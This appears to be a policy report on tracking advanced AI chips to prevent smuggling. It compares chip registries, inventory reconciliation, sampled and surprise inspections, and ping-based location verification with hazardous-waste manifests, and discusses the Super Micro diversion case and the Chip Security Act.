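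Developers are often the first to learn that their model weights have been stolen, so lower penalties for prompt reporting may do more than rewards. In the 1990s, EPA adopted an interim policy of reducing penalties for companies that found, corrected and disclosed their own violations, and the Inspector General's auditors strongly supported it. The policy excluded crimes, repeat violations and cases of imminent and substantial danger. The theft of a powerful model could easily count as such a danger, so under the same policy a developer might get no reduction for reporting the theft that the government most needed to know about.

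## AI chips as manifested goods: serial numbers, resellers and false end users

Chips are the closest thing to drums of solvent that AI policy might track. A chip is a physical object that can be in only one place, and someone has to transport it to its next owner. In several ways, it would be easier to track than solvent.

### Why a manifest suits chips better than waste

EPA wrote to about 400,000 businesses to find out which of them handled hazardous waste, but a chip regulator could start with two or three companies. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, a Convergence Analysis report written before the 2024 US election, put Nvidia and AMD's combined share of the high-end AI chip market at more than 95 percent. Both companies pay others to manufacture the chips they design, and manufacturing is just as concentrated. According to CSIS, the Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90 percent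 of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. A regulator could compare TSMC's count of the chips it made with the designer's count of the chips it sold, a check that waste regulators don't have.

Chips are also uniform, so they don't need the 10 percent tolerance that lets waste go missing from inside the drums. A typical AI server holds eight chips, so a buyer of 1,000 servers who counts 7,999 knows that one is missing. If each chip has a serial number, the buyer also knows which one, and a repair technician or customs officer could recognise it years later.

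At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, 8,000 chips cost $240 million, so their owner can afford some paperwork and will want them back if they disappear.

### A manifest for 1,000 servers

Chip designers often don't sell directly to the companies that use their chips. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), described a route through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. Each sale is an opportunity for smuggling.

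Suppose a designer sells 8,000 chips to a server maker, which builds 1,000 servers. A distributor buys the servers and sells them to a reseller, which sells them to a cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia. Smugglers have moved this many chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

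A waste manifest lists the final destination before the truck leaves, but a chip manifest often couldn't, because the designer may ship its chips before anyone has ordered the finished servers. The record would need a separate entry for each leg of the journey, listing one approved recipient and staying open until that recipient signs. Without the recipient's signature, a seller could claim to have passed on chips that it still had.

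The deadlines in this sketch are only illustrative.

| Party | What it signs | What triggers a report |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | A list of the 8,000 chips it has shipped, by serial number | No receipt from the server maker after 14 days |
| Server maker | A receipt for the chips, and a list of which eight went into each server | Chips missing after assembly, or no receipt from the distributor after 14 days |
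| Distributor | A receipt for the 1,000 servers, and the reseller's name | No receipt from the reseller after 14 days |
| Reseller | A receipt, and the end user's name, owners and installation address | No receipt from the end user after 14 days, or a change of end user or address |
| End user | A receipt, and a statement every six months that the servers are still at that address | A late statement, or a listed serial number that turns up somewhere else |

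A 14-day deadline is much shorter than the 60 days that waste generators get, but it should be workable because nobody would have to post or retype a form. A short deadline would also matter more than it does for waste, because smugglers can move a lot of chips in two months.

In the first four rows, the sender waits for a signed copy, much as in the waste manifest system. The last row has no counterpart in waste tracking. Once the cloud company has paid, the reseller has little reason to care whether a statement arrives six months later, so a registry run by the government or a third party would have to flag late statements.

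### When the record could end

A waste manifest usually closes within days, when the drums reach the incinerator, but the longest part of a chip's record would begin on arrival. The research group Epoch AI puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years, so the Malaysian company would sign six to twelve statements before its servers wore out.

Scrapping a chip is the only equivalent of incinerating hazardous waste. A recycler would sign for chips by serial number and confirm that it had destroyed each one. The recycler would have to be independent of the owner, or the two could falsify the paperwork and sell the chips, as Luminaire did with its ballasts.

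A resale should start a new leg of the manifest, with the same duties for the new owner. Resale is likely to be the weakest point in the system because the original designer has no part in the sale, the buyers are smaller and more numerous, and a bankrupt company's servers may go to the highest bidder at auction.

Export can't close the record either, because the main purpose of a chip manifest would be to find out what happens after that.

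A government could also stop tracking a model of chip once it no longer mattered. A better test of that than age alone would be whether barred buyers still pay well above the normal price for the chip. Several of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI has collected involve the A100, which it counts as less than a third as powerful as the later H100, and smugglers evidently still found buyers for it.

### What the Commerce Department has now

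The United States already has parts of such a system. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants export licences, which permit a sale to a particular buyer. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since November 19, 2026, BIS extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a higher than normal risk of diversion. Buyers with a US-headquartered parent company are exempt if the seller files reports. The rule also covers data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

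The five-country requirement covers re-exports and transfers within those countries as well as the first export, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A reseller in Malaysia would therefore need a licence to sell its 1,000 servers to a Malaysian data centre. This gives BIS legal authority over each transfer, but it relies on the reseller to apply.

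Sellers also rely on end-user statements, in which a buyer certifies who will use the chips and where. These are easy to falsify. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes the March 2026 arrest of three people accused of ordering 750 servers, worth about $170 million, and falsely certifying that the equipment wasn't going to China.

BIS sends officials abroad to do end-use checks, which verify that the goods are where they should be. According to Feldgoise, it also finds diversion through trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips and self-reporting by companies.

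BIS has equivalents of the waste system's permits, gener代ators' certifications and inspectors, but not of the signed manifest copy that the receiving facility must send back. If a licensed buyer resells its chips to a barred one, there is therefore no missing document to reveal the sale. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the initial export.

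### Proposals for a chip registry

Convergence Analysis proposed that BIS require chip companies to register every high-end chip they make and report its transfer to a new owner. It expected registration to be simple, since BIS would be dealing with two or three American companies. Reporting later transfers would be much harder, because many take place between two foreign companies. The United States uses the Foreign Direct Product Rule to claim authority over some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Convergence Analysis suggested expanding this rule and cutting off companies that failed to report.

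Other proposals combine a registry with checks on where the chips are. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends a centralised registry alongside electronic location checks. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends that a single body know each chip's intended location, even if the chip changes hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. This would fix a weakness of the waste system, where for decades each generator knew only about its own shipments. The Chip Security Act concentrates on detecting diverted chips. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) describes it as under negotiation within the annual defence bill.

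Convergence Analysis expected a global registry to reduce smuggling immediately. The registry might do so for chips that someone steals or resells without telling the previous seller, but it would do much less if the buyer signed for the chips and falsely reported still having them.

#### Cost

The paperwork should cost little compared with the chips. At $50 per server per sale, recording the 1,000 servers at all four sales would cost $200,000, or less than 0.1 percent of the price of the chips. Checking customers would cost more. CSIS expected the Chip Security Act to burden companies with audits, export procedures and plans for handling incidents, and a registry would require some of the same work. The burden would be heaviest for small resellers, as it was for small waste generators.

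#### Staffing

Reading the reports also takes staff and money. Convergence Analysis called BIS "severely underfunded" and pointed out that a president can order a registry but generally needs Congress to pay for it. CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg article from April on continuing staff shortages and licensing delays at BIS, and the November rule has since added five countries to the agency's work. CSIS wants more staff, officials posted to the main smuggling hubs and more end-use checks.

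A registry would increase this workload before reducing it. California's computer checks on waste manifests found mostly administrative errors. If chip resellers made as many, BIS would have to sort through thousands of harmless alerts to find the serious violations.

#### Confidentiality

A complete register would reveal who is building large computing clusters and where, which competitors, foreign intelligence services and thieves would all like to know. Foreign customers might also object to having their purchases reported to Washington. Convergence Analysis expected allies to complain about American surveillance, and CSIS warned that buyers could turn to suppliers they saw as more neutral.

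CSIS's main example is from July 2025, when Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. A register of sales avoids that complaint because it needs no new feature inside the chip, but the complaint about surveillance would remain. Having a third party hold the records and publishing only national totals would help, although foreign customers would still have to trust the third party to resist an American demand for the full list.

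### How many chips have gone astray

Indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, according to Feldgoise. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, covering about 157,000 chips. Two of the cases account for about 130,000 of those chips. One is the Super Micro case, which US prosecutors brought in March 2026. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

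Chips also reach China by more direct routes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

Known smuggling cases give only a rough minimum for the total. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This fits Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000, with a 90 percent range of 211,000 to about 1.1 million. Many of these chips are more powerful than an H100, so Epoch AI estimates that their combined computing power equals that of 660,000 H100s, which would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

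Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways and combined the results. The diversion method starts with the alleged cases, discounts them for false reports and chips that never arrived, and scales up the remainder to account for undetected smuggling. The result depends heavily on Epoch AI's assumption that about 25 percent of smuggling is detected, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If known cases brought 130,000 H100-equivalents into China, the total would be 520,000 at a 25 percent detection rate, about 160,000 at 80 percent, and 1.3 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI considers any detection rate from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

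The resale method multiplies the number of sellers in China, between 38 and 150 for 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without going through these sellers. Its central estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the diversion method.

The two results are fairly close, but this is weak support for either, because both methods draw on the same kind of journalism and probably count some of the same chips. Agreement with earlier estimates is also weak support, because the estimates aren't independent. CNAS (2025), a think tank's study, had a central estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, against Epoch AI's 169,000, but Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS. A third estimate, by the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure. It seems likely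 that hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled, but the available evidence doesn't show whether the total is closer to 200,000 or a million.

Customs records offer a more independent check, since neither smugglers nor journalists produced them. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the two countries record goods that pass through a port. EPA's auditors found a similar mismatch in waste imports.

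China's records may be useful for tracing smuggled chips because, as Epoch AI points out, selling them isn't illegal there. An importer in China has less reason to hide a shipment than the exporter who sent it. Sellers also have to advertise, which is how reporters found them. People who dump solvent don't need customers where they dump it, so waste investigators had no comparable market to watch.

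### The Super Micro prosecution

On March 19, 2026, US prosecutors unsealed charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations without naming Super Micro, which is not a defendant but has acknowledged that the case concerns people associated with it.

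According to the Justice Department, the men had a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", order servers as though for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The Justice Department's specific figure for diverted servers is at least $510 million, which covers only late April to mid-May 2025. Press reports often describe the whole $2.5 billion as diverted, while the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, alleges that most of Company-1's servers went to China.

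Prosecutors allege that the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records showing Company-1 as the end user. To satisfy Super Micro's compliance staff, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real servers. Super Micro audited one such warehouse in August 2025. Some of the same replicas allegedly reappeared at a later Commerce Department inspection. Sun and another broker allegedly put serial number stickers on them beforehand, and surveillance cameras recorded the work.

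Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds removed. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data centre space for its purchases.

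In October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The indictment dates the staged Commerce inspection to December 2025 and accuses Sun of lying to the officer who carried it out. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

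If the allegations are true, an ordinary chip manifest would have shown nothing wrong. Super Micro would have listed the servers it shipped, Company-1 would have signed for them, and no exception report would have been due. Company-1 would have had to lie again in the half-yearly statement, which it was allegedly willing to do.

### The five assumptions applied to chips

**Coverage** would be much better than for waste, at least for new chips. Most of the generators in GAO's cases had never registered, but regulators would notice if a chip company as large as Nvidia didn't. The first sale would still need checking, because a front company can order chips from a manufacturer. CSIS reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC this way. Those chips would have entered a registry under a false owner or not at all.

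Some chips would never need a transfer form. Convergence Analysis found that most designers other than Nvidia and AMD keep their chips and rent out access to them, much as waste generators handled most of their waste, by tonnage, on site. Registration at the factory would cover these chips, but a manifest that began with the first sale would miss them. Chips already in use are a bigger gap. Epoch AI's figures imply a worldwide stock of roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Designers' sales records would identify many of the first buyers, but current owners would have to come forward.

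A registry would probably exempt small sales, as waste law exempts very small generators. One of the cases in Epoch AI's list involved only six chips, so the exemption would let a few chips through. The greater danger is that a smuggler would split a large order into hundreds of small ones. Requiring sellers to add up each customer's purchases would catch this if the smuggler bought under one name, but not if the orders came from many shell companies.

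**Identity** holds well for chips because copying a chip's serial number doesn't produce another working chip. If Company-1's servers were in China, they weren't in its warehouse. The serial number is easier to copy. *Written Testimony*, which Allen gave to a House committee, cites a report by The Information that smugglers who heard of an inspection duplicated the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other servers. A central register would reveal when two owners claimed the same number, but a buyer in China has no reason to register the real server, so the inspector would see only the expected number on a substitute. A number that the chip could authenticate electronically would be far harder to fake than one on a sticker.

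**Independence** of the signers is the assumption most likely to fail. In the Super Micro case, the seller's staff and the buyer allegedly worked together, so each would have signed to confirm the other's lies. Luminaire achieved the same result by acting as both transporter and receiving facility. Collusion is a bigger risk with chips than with hazardous waste because there is more money to share. At the prices assumed earlier, diverting 8,000 chips would bring in $120 million in profit. A reliable manifest would therefore need signatures from people outside the sale. Super Micro's compliance staff were the closest to independent, but they worked for the seller, and a senior executive could allegedly overrule them.

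**Continuity** should survive server assembly if the server maker records which chips go into each machine. Chips don't blend, so they avoid the worst problem with tracking tankers of mixed solvent. If a distributor sells 600 of the servers to one buyer and 400 to another, the list can be split to match. Repairs are harder to track, like the rejected drums that EPA struggled to link to their original manifests. Replacing a failed chip changes a server's contents without a sale, and somebody has to record where the old chip went. If nobody does, a working chip could leave the data centre labelled as broken. Each resale adds another chance to lose a record, and the company that built the server may have no contact with its new owner.

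**Response** has the same weakness as in waste. A server maker may not want to report a customer that spends $2.5 billion, just as generators didn't want to report a cheap haulier. The government was also slow. If the indictment's dates are right, the Commerce inspection came about seven months after $510 million worth of servers left for China over roughly three weeks. Even a 14-day deadline would have done little against a buyer who signed on time.

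Discovering a diversion late is still useful, because a diverted chip keeps working for years and smugglers often smuggle again. Epoch AI argues that catching a repeat offender also exposes that offender's earlier deals. With serial numbers, investigators who found one diverted server could look up everyone who had signed for it, then list every other server that the same reseller had handled and ask to see them.

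## Checking the record against the world: stock counts, inspections and location signals

If the Super Micro allegations are true, the paperwork matched while many of the servers were in China. A regulator can catch that kind of lie only with evidence that neither the seller nor the buyer produced. It can send inspectors to count the chips, or time a signal from each chip to estimate its location.

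### Balancing the books

A count is useful only if inspectors know what number to expect. In a reconciliation, accountants calculate that number by taking the opening stock, adding receipts, and subtracting transfers and scrapped units, then compare it with the physical count.

Suppose the Malaysian cloud company that signed for 8,000 chips buys 400 more over the next year, sells 320 and scraps 80. It should still have 8,000, but inspectors find 7,600.

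| Entry | Chips | Who else has a record |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 8,000 | The reseller that delivered them |
| Plus purchases | 400 | The sellers |
| Minus sales | 320 | The buyers |
| Minus scrapped chips | 80 | The recycler |
| Expected stock | 8,000 | |
| Inspectors' count | 7,600 | |
| Missing | 400 | |

At $30,000 each, the missing chips cost $12 million. The company can't hide the gap by changing one number, because another party has a record of every purchase, sale and disposal. If it invents a sale of 400 chips, the regulator can ask the supposed buyer to produce them. A shell company could pose as the buyer, but then its own records would list 400 chips it doesn't have.

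Waste regulators lack a reliable starting figure for this sum, but for chips the factory's count supplies one.

Serial numbers make the check stricter. If the cloud company had sold 400 of its best chips to a barred buyer and filled the empty slots with older ones, the total would still be 8,000, but the serial numbers would not match the list. The list also stops a company with two data centres from moving the same chips between them to have them counted twice.

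A gap doesn't prove diversion, because a chip may be away for repair or a technician may have thrown it out without telling anyone. Even a huge gap can take a long time to explain. Nvidia inventoried the chips of the cloud company Megaspeed and found about 50,000 fewer than the company's reported imports. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and promised to keep investigating.

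### How many chips to check

Reading 8,000 serial numbers inside 1,000 servers would take a long time, so inspectors would normally check a sample. They should pick chips from the company's list and ask to see each one, because a sample taken from the racks would not reveal missing chips.

If 5 percent of the chips are missing, each random pick has a 95 percent chance of selecting a chip the company can present. The chance that all 60 picks do so is 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6 percent. A check of 60 chips therefore reveals at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time.

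| Chips missing out of 8,000 | Chance that a check of 60 finds a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 800 (10%) | 99.8% | 29 |
| 400 (5%) | 95% | 59 |
| 80 (1%) | 45% | About 290 |
| 8 (0.1%) | 6% | About 2,500 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet. Sixty checks would work about as well on 80,000 chips if 5 percent were missing. At Megaspeed, where more than a third of the reported imports were unaccounted for, ten random checks would have had about a 99 percent chance of finding a gap. Sampling is unlikely to find a single missing server, but a regulator trying to stop large-scale smuggling can probably accept that.

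The 60 chips need to be in 60 different servers, because smugglers move whole servers. If inspectors opened only eight servers and read all 64 serial numbers, their chance of finding the same 5 percent gap would drop to about 34 percent.

If three of the 60 chips checked are missing, the best guess is that 5 percent of the fleet is gone, but the true figure could plausibly be from 1 to 14 percent, or roughly 80 to 1,100 chips. Inspectors would then need to count the whole fleet.

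#### Real chips and surprise visits

All these figures assume that inspectors choose the sample and can tell a real chip from a fake, and neither assumption is safe. A company that chooses the sample will choose chips it still has. An inspector who read the stickers on 60 of the alleged Super Micro replicas would have found nothing missing, and a larger sample wouldn't have helped.

Those replicas didn't work, so switching them on would have exposed them. A stronger test verifies the chip's identity. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the inspector checks the signature against the designer's records. A sticker or an older chip can't produce that signature.

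Someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key, though. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* instead proposes identifying each chip by small physical quirks of its hardware. Their prototype re-identified up to 100 percent of chips, but only in small-scale tests. A regulator would need to know that the method still works across many thousands of nearly identical chips after years of wear.

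Inspections also work better unannounced, because a company with a week's notice can borrow servers or build replicas. If inspectors visited a random 20 percent of sites each year, the target for large waste generators, a data centre hiding a 5 percent gap would have about a 19 percent chance of exposure in any year and about a 65 percent chance over five years. A fixed visit every fifth year would cost the same and reach every site, but each site would know when to prepare.

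### What nuclear inspectors add

The best-developed system of this kind covers nuclear material. Operators of nuclear plants keep books much like the cloud company's, and their governments report the figures to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The difference between the books and the measured stock is called "material unaccounted for".

IAEA inspectors check the operator's measurements by weighing containers, measuring the radiation that the contents give off and sending samples to a laboratory. Between visits, they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether someone has opened a container. Seals would be harder to use in a data centre, where technicians have to replace failed parts, but inspectors could seal racks of spare or retired servers.

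Chips have a big advantage over plutonium because inspectors can count them exactly. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent. The uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as potentially enough for a bomb, so measurement error could hide the theft of a bomb's worth. Inspectors who carefully counted 8,000 chips could tell if even one was missing.

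Plutonium, however, is much easier to recognise. Inspectors can identify it inside a container by its radiation, whereas a dummy server emits nothing that distinguishes it from a real one that is switched off. For chips, inspectors have to rely on the electronic identity test instead of radiation detectors.

### Trackers hidden in shipments

In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had also secretly put location trackers in shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to be diverted to China. It relied on two people with direct knowledge of the tactic. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes the Reuters report and names Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD among the companies whose shipments were involved.

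Unlike a manifest, a hidden tracker doesn't depend on reports from anyone involved in the sale, and none of them know it is there. It also works while servers are in transit and switched off. But officials have to suspect a shipment before they put a tracker in it, so the results are weak evidence about other shipments. A tracker also can't show where the chips will be two years after delivery, and now that the tactic is public, smugglers have a reason to look for trackers.

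### Timing a signal

A regulator could check chips far more often if it didn't have to visit them. The leading proposal is ping-based location verification, which uses the time a chip takes to respond to a message to estimate how far away it is.

A trusted computer, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

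Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from the server to the chip and back, it has covered at most about 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay.

The table shows the shortest possible round trip in fibre to a landmark server in Singapore.

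| Where the chip is | Distance from Singapore | Shortest round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | About 300 km | 3 ms |
| Jakarta | About 900 km | 9 ms |
| Bangkok | About 1,400 km | 14 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | About 2,600 km | 26 ms |

A regulator that required an answer within 10 milliseconds would allow a data centre in Kuala Lumpur 7 milliseconds for detours and slow equipment, and would still rule out Shenzhen. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious regulator might widen the circle to a radius of 1,500 kilometres, which would still exclude Shenzhen by a wide margin.

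The method is hard to cheat because an operator can delay an answer but can't make a signal travel faster than light. A fast answer is therefore strong evidence that whatever holds the key is nearby. A slow answer is much weaker evidence that the chip has been moved, since it could be in China or just on a bad connection in Kuala Lumpur. So the method is better at supporting an honest owner's account than at proving that a dishonest owner has moved a chip.

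Researchers were working on similar ideas before anyone wanted to track AI chips. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes two systems that use delays measured from trusted computers to check whether a device is inside a particular region. An export regulator needs a similar check, because it already has an address on file for the chip and only needs to know whether that address is believable.

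#### How close the servers have to be

The circle can be too large to be useful near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so even a chip that responded to a server there in 2 milliseconds could be in China. Responses to several servers in different directions would narrow the area, but some places may remain ambiguous.

*AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* works through a less generous example, in which real traffic takes 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre, six times longer than light in fibre. A 6-millisecond round trip then puts the chip within 100 kilometres of the trusted server. A chip much farther away would fail the test even if it was where it should be, so a regulator would need trusted servers close to every large group of chips. The paper warns that these servers could be too expensive, especially in regions where smuggling is common.

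Other estimates are more encouraging. AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 landmark servers could cover the world, and that a firmware update might be enough to add location verification to existing chips. A regulator would need far fewer servers to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China than to confirm that it is in the right building.

IAPS prefers the ping method to GPS, even though GPS would be more precise, because pings are harder to falsify and the people a regulator most wants to find have the most reason to send a false location. A GPS receiver calculates its position from satellite signals that someone nearby can imitate, whereas the ping method relies on how long a reply takes to arrive.

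### CSET's comparison of five methods

In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published the most thorough comparison so far of ways to check where a chip is. Their report, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, covers five methods:

- physical inspections, in which someone visits the data centre
- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends hardware to be checked
- video inspections
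- inventory management tools, the software that companies use to keep track of their equipment
- geolocation, which includes GPS, pings, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to

They judged each method on whether its results are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that every other method fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. The security failures fit the Super Micro case, since anyone who can set out replicas for an inspector can also show them on video.

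The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips pings and inspections would find per dollar. Pings found at least as many as inspections in every scenario. Pings also become relatively cheaper as the number of chips grows, because one server can check many chips, while inspectors have to travel to every site.

The result held in all 10 million simulated scenarios, but it is only as reliable as the range of assumptions behind them. The simulations also compare the two methods only with each other, so pings could perform better in every scenario and still miss a large share of smuggled chips.

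CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". But it also finds significant shortcomings that limit the checks' effectiveness and net value, and it thinks these shortcomings have had too little attention. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter.

A chip can't answer a ping if it is switched off or disconnected, and some owners keep their computers off the internet for good security reasons. If 1 percent of a fleet of 100,000 chips were silent on a given day because of repairs, power cuts or network faults, a regulator would have 1,000 harmless alerts to sort through, much as California did with its unmatched manifests.

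This is why CSET recommends using the two methods together. Pings would cover the whole fleet cheaply, and inspectors would visit sites where chips had stopped responding or responded too slowly. If 40 servers in one data centre stopped responding in the same week, asking to see those 40 would be a much better use of an inspector's visit than checking a random sample of 60.

#### Who should run the system

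CSET recommends that BIS start by letting companies choose any method that meets the four criteria. After a trial period, BIS could require the best one or keep the choice open. CSET also wants a BIS-certified third party to operate the landmark and reporting servers.

That last recommendation is meant to avoid a conflict of interest, since a chip designer that ran the servers would be checking on its own best customers. Companies in the waste system have been reluctant to report their business partners. The trusted third party would also need to know where each chip was supposed to be, so the ping system can't work without something like the chip registry. A 5-millisecond response from Kuala Lumpur is reassuring only if the buyer had permission to install the chip there.

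### Nvidia's own tool

Nvidia has begun to check chip locations itself. On November 30, 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers confirm the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It uses data from the servers and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Nvidia will also continue its own checks at customers' sites.

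The requirement covers the kind of customer that has caused most concern, since Megaspeed is also a cloud company. But Fleet Intelligence still covers only a little over 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of several hundred thousand H100s into China by the end of 2025.

Fleet Intelligence also falls short of the independence that CSET recommends, because Nvidia supplies the tool and the customer runs it. A customer that is secretly shipping servers to China has a reason to interfere with it. Huang seemed to accept that a company tool wasn't enough when he told the senators that Nvidia had built it to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

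### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal duty rather than a company policy. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The revised text, as Rehman quotes it, would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether a chip has gone to a barred destination, as far as is practicable with the techniques available when the Act becomes law.

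This rule would apparently cover a chip already installed abroad only when somebody moved it to a new owner or country. A large share of the world's chips could therefore remain outside the system for several years.

The bill's reporting rule is the part closest to a waste manifest. The 2025 version, as CSIS summarised it, would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The 2026 version also calls for a report when the security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone astray, after a reasonable time for repairs. This works like an exception report, which is due whether or not the generator suspects the haulier. The change matters because a failed check is harder to avoid than credible evidence, which a company that benefits from ignorance can easily avoid finding.

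#### Inspections that the company can see coming

"Chip security mechanism" could mean facility inspections, company statements or location pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The Commerce Department would decide which to require. If it required only company statements, the Act would add little to the easily falsified end-user statements that sellers already rely on.

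Rehman's main criticism is that the bill doesn't require random inspections. Its wording, "periodic on-site audits or inventories", allows them, but a company could still get enough warning to move incriminating equipment. Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors use both random and scheduled visits. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the criticism requires only a plain reading of the bill. The sampling arithmetic also supports it, because a 95 percent chance of finding a gap means little if the company can fill the gap the night before the inspection.

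The Commerce Department could fix this in its own rules, since the word "periodic" allows surprise inspections. Putting random inspections in the Act would be safer, because a later administration under pressure from industry could relax a rule more easily than a law.

Rehman also objects that the deadlines have become longer since the bill's first version.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
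|---|---|---|
| Basic security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after the Act becomes law | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks | 180 days | 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Requirement to use stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2027, and stronger ones might not be until the end of 2030. The wait for the stronger ones would be about as long as the working life of a chip sold today. These are the latest dates, and the Commerce Department could move faster.

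Another clause would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Both reconciliation and pings depend on this record. Rehman thinks it should be compulsory, and the case seems strong, since a failed location check is hard to interpret without a record of where the chip should be.

#### Where the bill stands

Supporters are trying to pass the Act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In November 2026, the Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for inclusion. On December 3, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, signalled for the first time that he supported a group of chip measures, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

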